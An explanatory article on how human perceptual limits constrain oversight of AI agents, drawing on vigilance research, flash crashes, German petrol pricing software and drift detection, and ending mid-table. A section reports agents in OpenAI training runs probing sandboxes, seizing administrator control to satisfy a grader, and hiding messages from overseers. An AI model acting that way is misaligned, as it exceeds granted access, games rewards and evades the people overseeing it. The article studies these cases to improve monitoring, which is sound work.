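# Limits of human perception in observing AI activity at large scales of time and space

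## What a human observer can take in, and how much an AI agent produces

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people watch what AI systems do and step in when something goes wrong, so it depends on somebody noticing the activity. This is easy with a chatbot that answers one question at a time, since whoever asked the question also reads the answer. It is much harder with an AI agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or a payment service. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe such systems as planning and adapting across long sequences of actions under "only limited or intermittent human oversight".

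Agents now act faster than people can react, run for longer than people can pay attention, and work in groups too large and scattered for anyone to watch. Psychologists have measured these human limits since the nineteenth century, mostly using clock hands, X-rays and moving shapes on a screen. Their results apply only roughly to AI oversight, but they give a sense of how little people can take in.

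### From an act to a response

Gardhouse and colleagues open with an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. By the end of the month, the machine had lost money. Among other mistakes, Claude repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes for less than they cost.

Take one such sale and imagine what has to happen before a person corrects it. The payment software has to write an entry to a log, which is a stored, time-stamped record of events. Somebody has to open the log and get as far as that entry. This reader has to grasp that the price is lower than what the shop paid for the cube, a fact that probably sits in some other record. And all of this has to happen while it still matters, before the agent has sold the rest of the stock. So there are four ways to miss an act:

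1. Not recorded: the sale leaves no entry anywhere.
2. Recorded but not read: the entry exists and nobody opens it.
3. Read but not understood: somebody looks at the entry and sees an ordinary sale.
4. Understood too late: somebody works out what went wrong after the money is gone.

These problems are worth distinguishing because fixing one can leave another unchanged or make it worse. For example, doubling a company's logging doesn't help a reader who was already behind.

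The time between an act and its correction consists of two delays. Detection delay runs from the act until a person or a monitor identifies it as a problem. (A monitor is an automated check, often itself a model, that reads activity and raises alerts.) Response delay runs from then until the activity stops. For the metal cubes, the detection delay could be weeks and the response delay a minute, with little harm. An agent can delete a database in a few seconds, so a detection delay of one minute is already too long.

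Besides logs, records of agent activity include transcripts and traces. A transcript is the full record of one agent's run, including its messages, its tool calls and, where the operator keeps it, its reasoning. That reasoning is usually a chain of thought, the text a model writes before it answers or acts. A trace joins log entries through shared identifiers, so that an investigator can follow one task across several programs and machines. The term "coverage" can mean either the share of all activity that an operator records or the share that anyone checks. These shares can differ widely, since an operator could record every action and check one in a thousand.

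### Reaction time and reading speed

Simple reaction time is the minimal time a person needs to respond to a stimulus when there is nothing to decide, such as pressing a key when a light comes on. Francis Galton measured it in the nineteenth century and reported values below 190 milliseconds for young people, according to *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015). Recent large studies have found longer times, which Woods and colleagues attribute in part to delays in the computers that laboratories now use. *The Victorians were still faster than us* (Woodley of Menie, te Nijenhuis and Murphy, 2015) disputes their reading of the history. Galton kept only the fastest of three trials, and correcting for this raises his average to about 208 milliseconds. This disagreement hardly matters for oversight, since it concerns a few hundredths of a second.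 A person needs at least roughly a fifth of a second to press a key, even when the response requires no judgement.

An overseer normally has to start by reading. In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Most adults fall between 175 and 300. Textbooks had usually given 300 as the figure, but Brysbaert shows that it depended heavily on the tests used. In one popular test, students read 30-word paragraphs at primary-school level for less than two minutes. A ten-minute test with college-level paragraphs gave 212 words a minute.

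Training is unlikely to overcome this limit. When people read, their eyes make a series of brief stops, taking in seven or eight letters at each. Brysbaert quotes a rough estimate that four stops a second amounts to about 280 words a minute. He also cites a review that found that people cannot read more than 1,000 words a minute without severe loss of understanding.

Language models read and write in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. A transcript of one million tokens is therefore about 750,000 words. At 238 words a minute, reading it takes some 52 hours, or six and a half eight-hour working days without a break. The table gives the same calculation for other reading speeds, and its last column shows how fast an agent must produce text to match the reader's speed.

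| Reader | Words a minute | Hours for one million tokens | Equivalent in tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow end of the usual adult range | 175 | 71 | 3.9 |
| Average adult | 238 | 52 | 5.3 |
| Fast end of the usual adult range | 300 | 42 | 6.7 |
| Scanning for particular words | 650 | 19 | 14.4 |

The time an agent needs to write the same transcript depends on the model and the hardware. At fifty tokens a second, a round figure assumed for illustration, the million tokens take about five and a half hours, and nine or ten people reading without a break could between them just keep pace with one agent. Any agent that sustains more than about five tokens a second writes faster than the average person reads.

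A transcript can grow faster than the agent writes, because it includes files the agent opened and the output of commands, which can arrive all at once. Time spent waiting for tools slows its growth. Brysbaert's average of 238 words a minute comes from ordinary prose, whereas transcripts mix prose with code, file paths and error messages, which a reader can hardly understand at that speed. So 52 hours is probably too low for a careful reading. A reviewer could skip repeated passages or scan. The scanning rate in the table comes from Ronald Carver, a reading researcher who proposed five reading "gears", of which Brysbaert accepts only the distinction between reading and scanning. At that rate the transcript takes 19 hours, but scanning finds only the words that the reviewer already knew to look for.

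### Long watches and rare events

The sum also assumes that the reader is as alert in the last hour as in the first. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies review of how people perform at monitoring, traces research on this problem to the Second World War. Radar observers on British aircraft flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching for blips that indicated German submarines. Although they were well trained and motivated, they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked for help, and in 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory with his Clock Test. Noyes, in a short history of such research, explains that participants watched a clock-like device that moved in single steps and had to spot the occasional double step. Accuracy fell by about 10 percent after half an hour, then declined more slowly over the rest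 of the two-hour session.

Many later experiments found the same pattern. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. People also do worse when harmless events come quickly, even if the proportion of real signals stays the same. A person watching an agent's actions scroll past may therefore miss more problems when the actions come quickly.

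The National Academies explain that researchers can separate an observer's sensitivity (how well the person tells a signal from a non-signal) from the observer's criterion (how sure the person must be before reporting one). In many experiments, sensitivity holds steady over time but the criterion becomes stricter, perhaps because observers learn that real signals are rare. They then make fewer correct detections and fewer false alarms. Sensitivity declines mainly in demanding tasks, where signals are faint, events come fast or the observer must hold things in memory. Live monitoring of an agent seems closer to these tasks, though Mackworth's clock is very different from a screen of shell commands.

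Results for complex displays are mixed. In some experiments, observers watched 6 to 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, though they missed signals throughout. According to Noyes, Mackworth found that shorter watches, breaks and feedback improved performance.

Rarity does damage of its own, even in a short session. The technical term is base rate, meaning how common harmful acts are among all acts. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people search cluttered images for tools among other objects. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed 7 percent of the tools. When one image in a hundred did, they missed 30 percent. In the vocabulary of monitoring, their recall, the share of targets that they flagged, fell from 93 to 70 percent though the task had not changed. (The companion measure is the false-positive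 rate, the share of harmless cases that a check flags.)

People miss a larger share of targets when the targets are even rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 forbidden items. Players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

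Haste may explain some of these misses. When experimenters let observers correct their last answer, the observers caught mistakes they had made by responding too quickly, which led the experimenters to doubt that rarity itself causes the misses. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites evidence that trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss rare targets, and describes the effect as stubborn. The second view looks better supported for professional work. In breast screening, radiologists can take a second look, yet they miss 20 to 30 percent of cancers, which are present in three or four of every thousand women, according to figures collected in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016). Rarity may not account for all of those misses, but a person reviewing an agent that mostly does its job would face a similar search.

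### Following several things at once

Pylyshyn and Storm (1988), in *Tracking multiple independent targets*, tested how well people can track several moving objects at once. They showed seven students ten identical plus signs, one to five of which flashed at the start to mark them as targets. All ten then moved at random for 7 to 15 seconds while the students kept their eyes on a square in the middle of the screen. Whenever one of the plus signs briefly turned into a solid square, the students were to press a key only if it was a target. With five targets, they responded correctly 85.6 percent of the time, and the worst of them missed 28 percent. Responses took 0.6 to 0.7 seconds, about three times as long as a simple reaction, and slowed as the number of targets rose.

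*Design guidelines for animated data visualization based on perceptual capacity limits* (2026) reports that later research puts the usual limit at around four objects, and lower when the objects are crowded or fast. The limit can be higher when objects move slowly enough. *Multiple Object Tracking Without Pre-attentive Indexing* cites an experiment in which people followed eight slow-moving objects with 94 percent accuracy. It also cites a finding that after ten seconds, people could still tell targets from the rest 70 percent of the time, but could say which target was which only 30 percent of the time. Similarly, someone overseeing many agent windows could know that one agent has access to the payment account but lose track of which one. Supervising agents differs from tracking moving objects, though, and how many agents one person can supervise depends on the work.

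### Senses, attention and understanding

These limits involve the senses, attention and understanding. An observer can't perceive an event that lasts only a millisecond or happens on a machine nobody is looking at. Observers can also miss an event in plain view because they are looking elsewhere, have grown tired or don't expect anything to happen. Even when they see an event, they may not understand it.

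Researchers have tested a version of this division in radiology. Wolfe describes how they used eye tracking to sort the tumours that radiologists miss. In search errors, the radiologist's eyes never land on the tumour. In recognition errors, they rest on it for less than about half a second. In decision errors, they rest on it for longer, but the radiologist draws the wrong conclusion or none. By the traditional estimate, each type accounts for about a third of misses.

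Observers can fail to report even a large, strange object. Wolfe's group placed a picture of a gorilla in a stack of chest scans and asked 24 radiologists to look for signs of lung cancer. Four of them reported the gorilla. The radiologists were looking for small, round, white spots, and the gorilla was big, black and irregular. A reviewer who reads a transcript for leaked passwords could similarly miss the agent doing something else entirely. Gradual change is also hard to notice because no single moment stands out.

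Instruments can greatly extend the senses. Software can record events that last a microsecond, replay them slowly, and show logs from many machines on one screen. But these tools don't increase the observer's attention, and they often use some of it. Replaying one minute of activity a hundred times slower makes every step visible, but the replay lasts an hour and forty minutes. Newer medical scanners may create a similar problem, according to Wolfe. They replace one flat image with a stack of slices, which makes a suspicious shape much less ambiguous, but there are signs that search errors make up a larger share of the misses than before. Wolfe suggests that radiologists may overestimate how much of the stack they have examined, though his data were too limited to settle the question.

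Network security went through this earlier and on a larger scale. According to Stevens (2020), in *Knowledge in the grey zone*, people lack the senses and mental capacity to process the volume of data that security software produces, so the industry automated the collection and filtering. The filters then raised alerts, many of which needed human review, and the alerts multiplied until there were again more than people could handle. False alarms took up more of the analysts' time, and the industry added another layer of automation to sort the alerts.

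Understanding is even harder to extend with an instrument, because it often depends on information outside the record. A reader of the vending-machine log can see every price to the cent and still overlook the sale of the cube because they don't know what the shop paid for it.

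## Activity faster than people can react

Working out what an agent has done takes time, and the agent keeps acting in the meantime. A short formula gives the number of acts it can finish before anyone stops it:

acts before the stop = rate × (detection delay + response delay)

The rate covers all the agents in question, and the detection delay starts with the first act that should have raised concern. Suppose 1,000 agents each act once every ten seconds, for a total of 100 acts a second. They complete 360,000 acts if people take an hour to notice the problem and stop them, but at most 100 if a program does so within one second.

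Because the formula adds the two delays, shortening the smaller one achieves little. If people take 50 minutes to notice and ten minutes to respond, an instant off switch would prevent only 60,000 of the 360,000 acts. A 30-minute response target, such as OpenAI's, would allow 180,000 acts even with instant detection.

Most of these acts may well be harmless, but if one in a thousand does damage, an hour's delay means 360 harmful acts. The formula assumes a steady rate, so it underestimates the number of acts when agents start new agents or trigger each other. Watching live doesn't help much, because at 100 acts a second an overseer would fall behind even if every log entry were one word long.

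### The crash of 6 May 2010

Computer programs were doing much of the trading on stock markets well before anyone deployed AI agents, so automated trading is the longest-studied case of activity at this speed. Its best-known failure came on 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within about twenty minutes. Two weeks later, Schapiro (2010), chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, gave the Senate a timeline in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*. At 2.42 p.m. the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large companies, was 3.9 percent below the previous day's close. By 2.47 it was down 9.16 percent, and it then regained 543 points in about a minute and a half. One share opened above $40, sold for a penny, and closed above $40. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades, in 326 securities.

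The SEC investigated with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. Their report, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, describes two liquidity crises, meaning sudden shortages of traders willing to deal near the current price. The first hit the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index, and the second hit individual shares. A mutual fund had set a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program aimed for 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Meanwhile, high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing the same contracts back and forth. This raised the volume, and a program tied to volume sells faster when volume rises. According to passages of the report printed by Mother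 Jones (2010), E-mini prices fell by more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes.

Nanex, a market-data firm, rejected this account. It blamed a flood of price quotes and delays in data feeds, and argued that most of the fund's selling came after prices had hit bottom (described in Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012, *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*). The regulators' figures fit that timing, since the program had sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts when E-mini prices reached their low at 2.45 p.m. But those 35,000 contracts still exceeded the 30,000-contract gap between what fundamental sellers sold and what fundamental buyers bought.

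Traders could see prices collapsing on their screens, but explaining the collapse took much longer. Schapiro counted more than 17 million trades in listed shares between 2 and 3 p.m., or about 4,700 a second. The SEC did not have the data to explain them and had to ask the exchanges, according to The Fiscal Times. *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* (2010) notes that the two agencies' staffs released preliminary findings after twelve days. The final report came out on 30 September, according to the dates in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Regulators had taken 147 days to explain about twenty minutes of trading, and Nanex still disagreed with their explanation. The SEC (2012) later ordered the exchanges to build a shared audit trail, but it was still unbuilt on the crash's fifth anniversary, according to Fortune (2015).

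### Price jumps that last less than a second

While studying the crash, Nanex found that individual shares had also been crashing, on a much smaller scale and much faster. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for such crashes and similar upward spikes. They found 18,520 cases in which a price moved at least ten times in one direction without a reversal and changed by more than 0.8 percent, all in under 1.5 seconds. A crash and a spike shown in the paper each lasted 25 milliseconds, about an eighth of a person's simple reaction time.

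Johnson and colleagues then compared the shortest events with longer ones. For events lasting more than a second, the sizes of the price changes closely followed a power law, a pattern in which large changes are rarer than small ones by the same ratio at every scale. They found that this pattern broke down when they included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or spikes shorter than about 950. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate, and in many activities a person needs at least about a second to notice a cue and physically respond. Johnson and colleagues concluded that machines alone set prices below these thresholds.

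They explain the change with a model in which N traders choose strategies based on the last *m* price movements, which allows 2^(*m*+1) different strategies. When strategies outnumber traders, few traders share one, and the typical price swing grows roughly with the square root of N. Programs that must act within milliseconds have to be simple and use little history, so they have fewer strategies to choose from. Once traders outnumber strategies, groups of them make the same move at the same time, and swings grow in proportion to N. A hundredfold increase in traders would make the swings about ten times larger in the first case and a hundred times larger in the second.

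The match with human reaction times is suggestive, but the price data did not show who made each trade. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that testing other explanations may require that information.

Golub and colleagues offered such a rival explanation after examining 5,140 of these events from four turbulent months, which lasted 413 milliseconds on average. They traced 68 percent to intermarket sweep orders and another 5 percent to exchanges forwarding orders automatically, but couldn't classify the rest. US rules prevent an exchange from ignoring a better price elsewhere, but they protect only the best price that each exchange displays. With a sweep order, a trader sends just enough to the other exchanges to take the offers at those best prices. The first exchange can then fill the remainder from its own list of offers at worse and worse prices, even when other exchanges have better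 offers further down their lists. In October 2008, a run of 58 trades, all but the first labeled as sweeps, lowered Goldman Sachs's share price by 1.6 percent in less than 400 milliseconds, and the price recovered immediately.

Johnson and colleagues had argued against a regulatory cause because crashes and upward spikes were about equally common, whereas a rule such as the restriction on betting against a falling share works in only one direction. That argument doesn't apply to sweep orders, which can exhaust either offers to buy or offers to sell. Golub and colleagues found 2,380 crashes and 2,760 spikes. Their evidence is also limited, because the label on an order shows how it reached the market but not whether a person or a program decided to send it.

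Later studies also weaken the idea that most of these events come from programs reacting to one another. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, found that a single order caused the largest part of the price change in at least 60 percent of the events they examined. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, found 526 events among 100 heavily traded shares in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. A third of the 2021 events happened on 28 January, when traders who had bet against certain shares rushed to buy them back. Henrichs and colleagues attribute many of the events to brief shortages of offers, which arise when traders cancel orders. During such a shortage, a large order from a human or a machine can move the price a long way.

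The cause matters for the remedy, because an exchange could fix a routing rule without slowing anybody down. It makes no difference to a person watching the market, since the event is over before they can respond. Few people look at the records afterwards, so in the terms used earlier, these events are recorded but not read. *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* reports that about a dozen such events occur every day in the US stock market, and that many market participants have stopped tracking them because they are so common.

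### Races that leave no record

A record can look complete and still omit most of what happens at these speeds. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, studied races between traders on the London Stock Exchange. A race starts when news makes a displayed price out of date. Several firms' programs try to trade at the old price while the firm that offered it tries to cancel. The first attempt to arrive succeeds and the others fail. For companies in the FTSE 100 index, races happened about once a minute in each share, and the most common length was 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). Races made up about a fifth of trading volume.

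Researchers had missed these races because they usually worked with order-book data, which list the offers to buy and sell and how they change. A failed order changes nothing in the book, so the losers don't appear and the race looks like one ordinary trade. Aquilina and colleagues found the losers by using the messages that passed between traders and the exchange, which include failed attempts. An operator that logs only the changes its agents make would also miss failed attempts. If an agent tried a hundred passwords before one worked, the log would show one normal login.

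### Pausing the market

Exchanges can give people time to react by pausing trading. On 6 May 2010, trading in the E-mini contract paused automatically just as prices reached their low. Duffy (2010), testifying for the exchange where the contract trades, described a fall of 12.75 points in about half a second. The gap between the best offers to buy and sell widened to 26 times its usual size for less than a millisecond, and at 2:45:28 p.m. the exchange's software halted trading for five seconds. During such a pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completes none of them (IFM, 2011). The pause is meant to break a chain reaction in which falling prices trigger standing orders to sell, which push prices down further.

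The pause seems to have worked. Prices stabilised afterwards, and CME Group, which owns the exchange, reports that the contract then rose by more than 40 points, or nearly 4 percent. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, selling pressure eased and buyers came back, although the mutual fund's program went on selling until 2.51. The episode suggests that a stop can help before anyone understands the problem, but one case can't show what prices would have done without the pause.

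The pause applied only to the futures. The Dow kept falling until 2.47 p.m., when it was down 9.16 percent. That fall was too small to trigger the existing circuit breaker, a rule that halts the whole stock market. The New York Stock Exchange did slow trading in individual shares by switching from automated trading to a manual auction after large price moves. Schapiro reported that observers disagreed about the effect. Some thought that orders had gone to faster exchanges, leaving fewer buyers overall, while others thought that the slowdown had attracted buyers.

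The exchanges responded by proposing that they all stop trading an S&P 500 share at the same time, for five minutes, if its price moved by more than 10 percent within five minutes. A pilot scheme started that June. Such a pause stops everyone from trading the share, including investors who did nothing wrong and may urgently need to sell. Lowering the threshold would catch more crashes but stop these investors more often. A 10 percent threshold would miss the average event in Golub and colleagues' sample, a price change of 2.45 percent in less than half a second.

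### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

The same calculation of delay applies to any fast activity, as does the problem that pausing activity in one place can shift it to another. Suspending an agent on one server may achieve little if copies on other servers continue the same task. Johnson and colleagues' model of crowding could also apply to AI agents, because thousands of them may run on the same underlying model and respond alike to the same event. But this extrapolates from a simplified model of traders, which Johnson and colleagues did not test on AI agents.

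A single AI agent is far slower than a trading program. If it acts every ten seconds, there is plenty of time for an automated check between acts, and sometimes for a human one. But human checks become difficult again when there are many agents. If a person needed five seconds to approve each act, it would take 500 people working without a break to keep up with the 1,000 agents in the earlier example.

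Exchanges also have advantages that operators of AI agents mostly lack. A falling price is a simple warning sign that software can measure in the same way for every share, but no single number shows that something has gone wrong when agents write code, send messages and spend money. All orders for a share pass through a limited set of exchanges, which can refuse to execute them and can cancel bad trades afterwards. An agent may work across many companies' systems, and some of its actions can't be undone, such as sending an email that somebody has already read. Pausing an agent can also do harm, for example if it is halfway through moving a database.

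Legal scholars have begun to examine these differences, so far more through argument than measurement. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, warns that monitoring and enforcement might not work for agents operating at "superhuman speed and scale". Gardhouse and colleagues argue that regulators who check only periodically lack the tools to intervene in what agents do. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that courts answer questions about agents' conduct slowly and after the fact. They propose software that checks each act against machine-readable legal terms as it happens, and a way to withdraw an agent's authority. This would reduce both delays, but they list empirical validation as an open question.

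Computer security has a safeguard closer to a trading halt. Blycha and colleagues describe a platform that the chip company NVIDIA launched in September 2026. It confines each agent to a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer, and can quarantine an agent that tries to leave. The quarantine runs from separate hardware, which should make it harder for the agent to interfere. Software can check whether an agent is trying to cross the sandbox's boundary, just as it can check whether a price has reached a limit. This check doesn't protect against mistakes an agent makes inside the sandbox, such as selling metal cubes below cost.

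## Changes too slow to notice

People have plenty of time to react to a slow change, but they often miss it, even when the records are complete and somebody is reading them.

### Pictures that change while people watch

Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, showed people photographs in which one thing changed over 12 seconds. In one set, an object such as the chimney of a house faded in or out. In the other, something changed colour. The participants knew to look for a change, and at the end they clicked where they thought it was. Other participants saw the original and the altered photograph one after the other, with a blank grey screen between them for a quarter of a second. A third group saw a single photograph and guessed what might change. In a separate control experiment, the altered photograph replaced the original instantly.

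| Type of change | Found when gradual | Found across a blank screen | Found when instant | Guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object appears or disappears | 64% | 57% | 97% | 16% |
| Colour changes | 31% | 41% | 92% | 20% |

Each main condition had only 11 to 13 people. The difference between gradual changes and changes across a blank screen could be due to chance for objects, and is only just statistically significant for colours. The difference between gradual and instant changes is far larger. Lucky guesses may also have inflated the detection rates. If people who noticed nothing guessed as well as the third group did, only about one in seven actually saw the gradual colour changes.

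Bigger changes were no easier to find. A sudden change produces a flicker that draws the eye, but people see a gradual one only if they happen to be attending to the right place. Simons and colleagues suggest that people expect any visible change to catch their attention, so they don't bother to memorise the picture. One participant in a pilot study realised that the changes weren't catching her attention, so she studied the picture at the start, closed her eyes until the end, and compared the final picture with what she remembered. Someone reviewing an agent could similarly compare this week's transcripts with those from three months ago.

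Over months or years, people may also lose track of the starting point. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) used more than two billion Twitter posts to study how Americans talk about the weather. Unusual temperatures prompted fewer comments where people had experienced similar ones in recent years. The pattern suggested that people judge what is normal by the weather of roughly the past two to eight years. The mood of their posts worsened as much as before, so they still minded the weather even though they found it less worth mentioning. An engineer who has seen agents try odd workarounds every day for a year may similarly stop reporting them.

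### Petrol prices in Germany

German petrol stations must report every price change within a minute to a public authority, which passes the prices on to websites, phone apps and car navigation systems. Few markets have such a complete record. Drivers consult it all the time, but it was economists who found that pricing software may have made petrol more expensive.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018. Trade publications indicated that pricing software using artificial intelligence became widely available in Germany in 2017, but stations don't announce that they have bought it. The researchers had to infer this from the prices, in three steps:

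1. For each station, they calculated how often it changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded when a rival changed its price.
2. For each of these measures, they looked for a structural break, a point at which a station's behaviour shifts to a new pattern. They tested every week in a long window and picked the one with the strongest evidence of a shift.
3. If the breaks in at least two measures fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter.

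A single break could have many causes, such as a new manager, but two at nearly the same time are harder to explain. About 30 percent of stations met the test, and most of the breaks came in mid-2017, as one would expect if the software caused them.

Comparing adopters with other stations would still be misleading, because a station might buy the software when its local market is changing anyway. Assad and colleagues therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a sign of whether head office was supporting it. Head office support can make adoption cheaper for a station, but it probably doesn't depend on conditions at that station.

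On this basis, adoption raised a station's margin, the gap between its price and the wholesale cost, by 0.8 cents a litre, or about 9 percent. The average margin didn't change significantly at stations with no competitor in their postcode. In postcodes with two stations, margins didn't change if one adopted the software but rose by 3.2 cents, or 38 percent, if both did. This suggests that the software weakened competition, because better forecasts of demand or wholesale costs should have helped a lone station too.

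The team later changed its measures. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) describes a version that also looks at how stations respond to oil prices and local weather. It identifies only about 20 percent of stations as adopters but finds a larger rise in margins, of roughly 15 percent. The size of the estimated effect therefore depends on how researchers infer adoption. The pattern across markets has been more consistent. The journal version, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), again found that margins in markets with two or three stations rose only if all of them adopted.

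The evidence for the delay comes from the 2021 version. After both stations in a postcode had adopted, margins were higher by 0.6 cents in the first six months, 1.2 cents in the next six and 3.9 cents after that. Only the last figure is statistically significant at the 5 percent level, so Assad and colleagues conclude that margins took about a year to start rising. But the estimates are imprecise, and the last one is compatible with anything from about 0.4 to 7.4 cents. The data fit a slow climb from the beginning about as well as a rise after a year of no change. A driver would hardly have noticed either one, because average prices in these postcodes rose by about 4 cents a litre, or two euros on a 50-litre tank, and prices already fluctuated by more than that.

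Another measure changed sooner. Within six months of both stations adopting, the chance that one answered the other's price cut with its own cut within five minutes had risen by 6 percentage points, and after a year it had risen by 23. Stations did not become quicker to follow price increases. From these quick responses to cuts, each program would learn that undercutting is unprofitable, because its rival matches the lower price before many customers switch. Undercutting did nearly disappear. An analyst who tracked responses to price cuts might have spotted a change months before one who tracked margins. However, quick responses to rivals helped to identify the adopters, so part of the rise follows from the method, and the difference between responses to cuts and to increases is more informative.

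The method can't show that any particular station used the software, or whether neighbouring stations bought it from the same company. It also doesn't prove that programs learned to avoid competing. Assad and colleagues point to simulations in which pricing programs needed about 500,000 rounds to learn this, or about a year at one round a minute. That could explain a year's delay, but so could station owners gradually learning to trust the software and changing its settings less often. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies. They call for a census of pricing software, which would replace the inferred adoption dates with real ones.

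### Trends in OpenAI's training records

A model can also change gradually while an AI company trains it. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks and an automated grader rewards the successful attempts, which makes the model more likely to repeat what it did. If a forbidden shortcut earns a reward, the model learns to take it.

After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test in July 2026, OpenAI searched the records of millions of past runs for earlier signs of such behaviour. It found that "out-of-bounds infrastructure probing" had become more common during one of the training runs behind the main model involved. Agents were exploring and exploiting the computer systems around them in ways their tasks didn't call for. One agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site with an exact time of last update, but the site had no way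 to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser ran with full administrator rights and used them to take control of the machine. It then changed the time directly, and the grader rewarded it.

OpenAI also measured how often agents communicated with each other without permission, for example by hiding a question in a web address that other agents could read. The overall rate stayed roughly flat during the training run, but more serious cases, such as passing on data that other agents weren't meant to have, rose sharply.

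The two trends are compatible if serious cases are a small share of the total. Suppose that 100 in every 10,000 runs contain unauthorised messages, and that one of these is serious. If ten are serious a few weeks later and the total is still 100, the overall rate hasn't changed but serious cases have increased tenfold. An observer tracking only the total would miss this increase, however carefully they watched. To see it, they would have to count serious cases separately, which requires deciding in advance what counts as serious.

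OpenAI made that decision afterwards. It acknowledges that hindsight made this kind of behaviour easier to find, and that it had previously focused its monitoring of chains of thought on internal coding work rather than research runs, so it recorded this activity but didn't read it. OpenAI examined the training run because of what the model later did, so the trends don't show how common such drift is in other models.

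OpenAI also found that the longer a model could work on a task in the security test, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and join an improvised message board. Agents used the board to leave notes for each other in a shared software store. This matters for oversight because longer runs are also harder for people to follow.

The pattern has at least two possible explanations. One is that an agent might become more willing to break rules as its permitted options run out. OpenAI favours this explanation, and its data on difficult tasks support it. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

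The other reason is that a longer run offers more opportunities. If an agent has a constant one-in-a-thousand chance of misbehaving at each step, it will misbehave at least once in about 10 percent of runs of 100 steps and 63 percent of runs of 1,000 steps, even though its behaviour is no worse in the longer runs. OpenAI reports participation by reasoning effort, meaning how much thinking it allowed the agent, which can't separate the two explanations. Comparing the number of incidents per thousand steps early and late in the same run would help. The distinction matters because splitting the same work into shorter runs would reduce the total number of incidents if agents get worse as they go on, but would make no difference if the risk at each step is constant and the total number of steps stays the same.

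### A test that adds up small changes

OpenAI now plans to set thresholds for misbehaviour during training, with stronger responses to more severe cases. A fixed threshold works well for detecting a sudden jump but poorly for a small, lasting increase, because each reading is checked separately, without taking earlier readings into account.

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total instead. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 as a method for inspecting factory output. The total after reading number t is

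S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − μ − k)

where x_t is the new reading, μ is the normal average and k is an allowance for random variation. The test starts with a total of zero. It adds the amount by which each new reading exceeds μ + k, or subtracts the shortfall if the reading is lower. The total can't fall below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't build up credit that would hide a later rise. When the total exceeds a chosen level h, the test raises an alarm.

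Suppose a company checks the same number of agent runs each day and normally finds probing in an average of 16 of them, with a standard deviation (the typical size of the random variation) of 4. It sets k to half a standard deviation, or 2, and h to five standard deviations, or 20. The true average then rises to 20.

| Day | Runs with probing | Reading minus 18 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
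| 1 | 17 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 21 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 19 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 15 | −3 | 1 |
| 5 | 23 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 22 | 4 | 10 |
| 7 | 20 | 2 | 12 |
| 8 | 24 | 6 | 18 |
| 9 | 19 | 1 | 19 |
| 10 | 22 | 4 | 23 |

The total exceeds 20 on the tenth day. A common fixed threshold, three standard deviations above the average, is 28 here, and no reading comes near it.

Ten days is also about the average delay for a shift of this size. Once the average has risen by one standard deviation, the running total gains half a standard deviation per reading, so it gains five in about ten readings. Each reading has only a 2.3 percent chance of exceeding the fixed threshold, so the average wait with that method is 1 ÷ 0.023, or about 44 readings.

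Lowering the fixed threshold would shorten the wait but cause more false alarms. The next table compares four settings. The comparison assumes that readings vary independently around their average, following a bell curve, and that only increases matter. SD means standard deviation.

| Test | Readings between false alarms | Delay for a rise of 0.5 SD | Delay for a rise of 1 SD | Delay for a rise of 3 SD |
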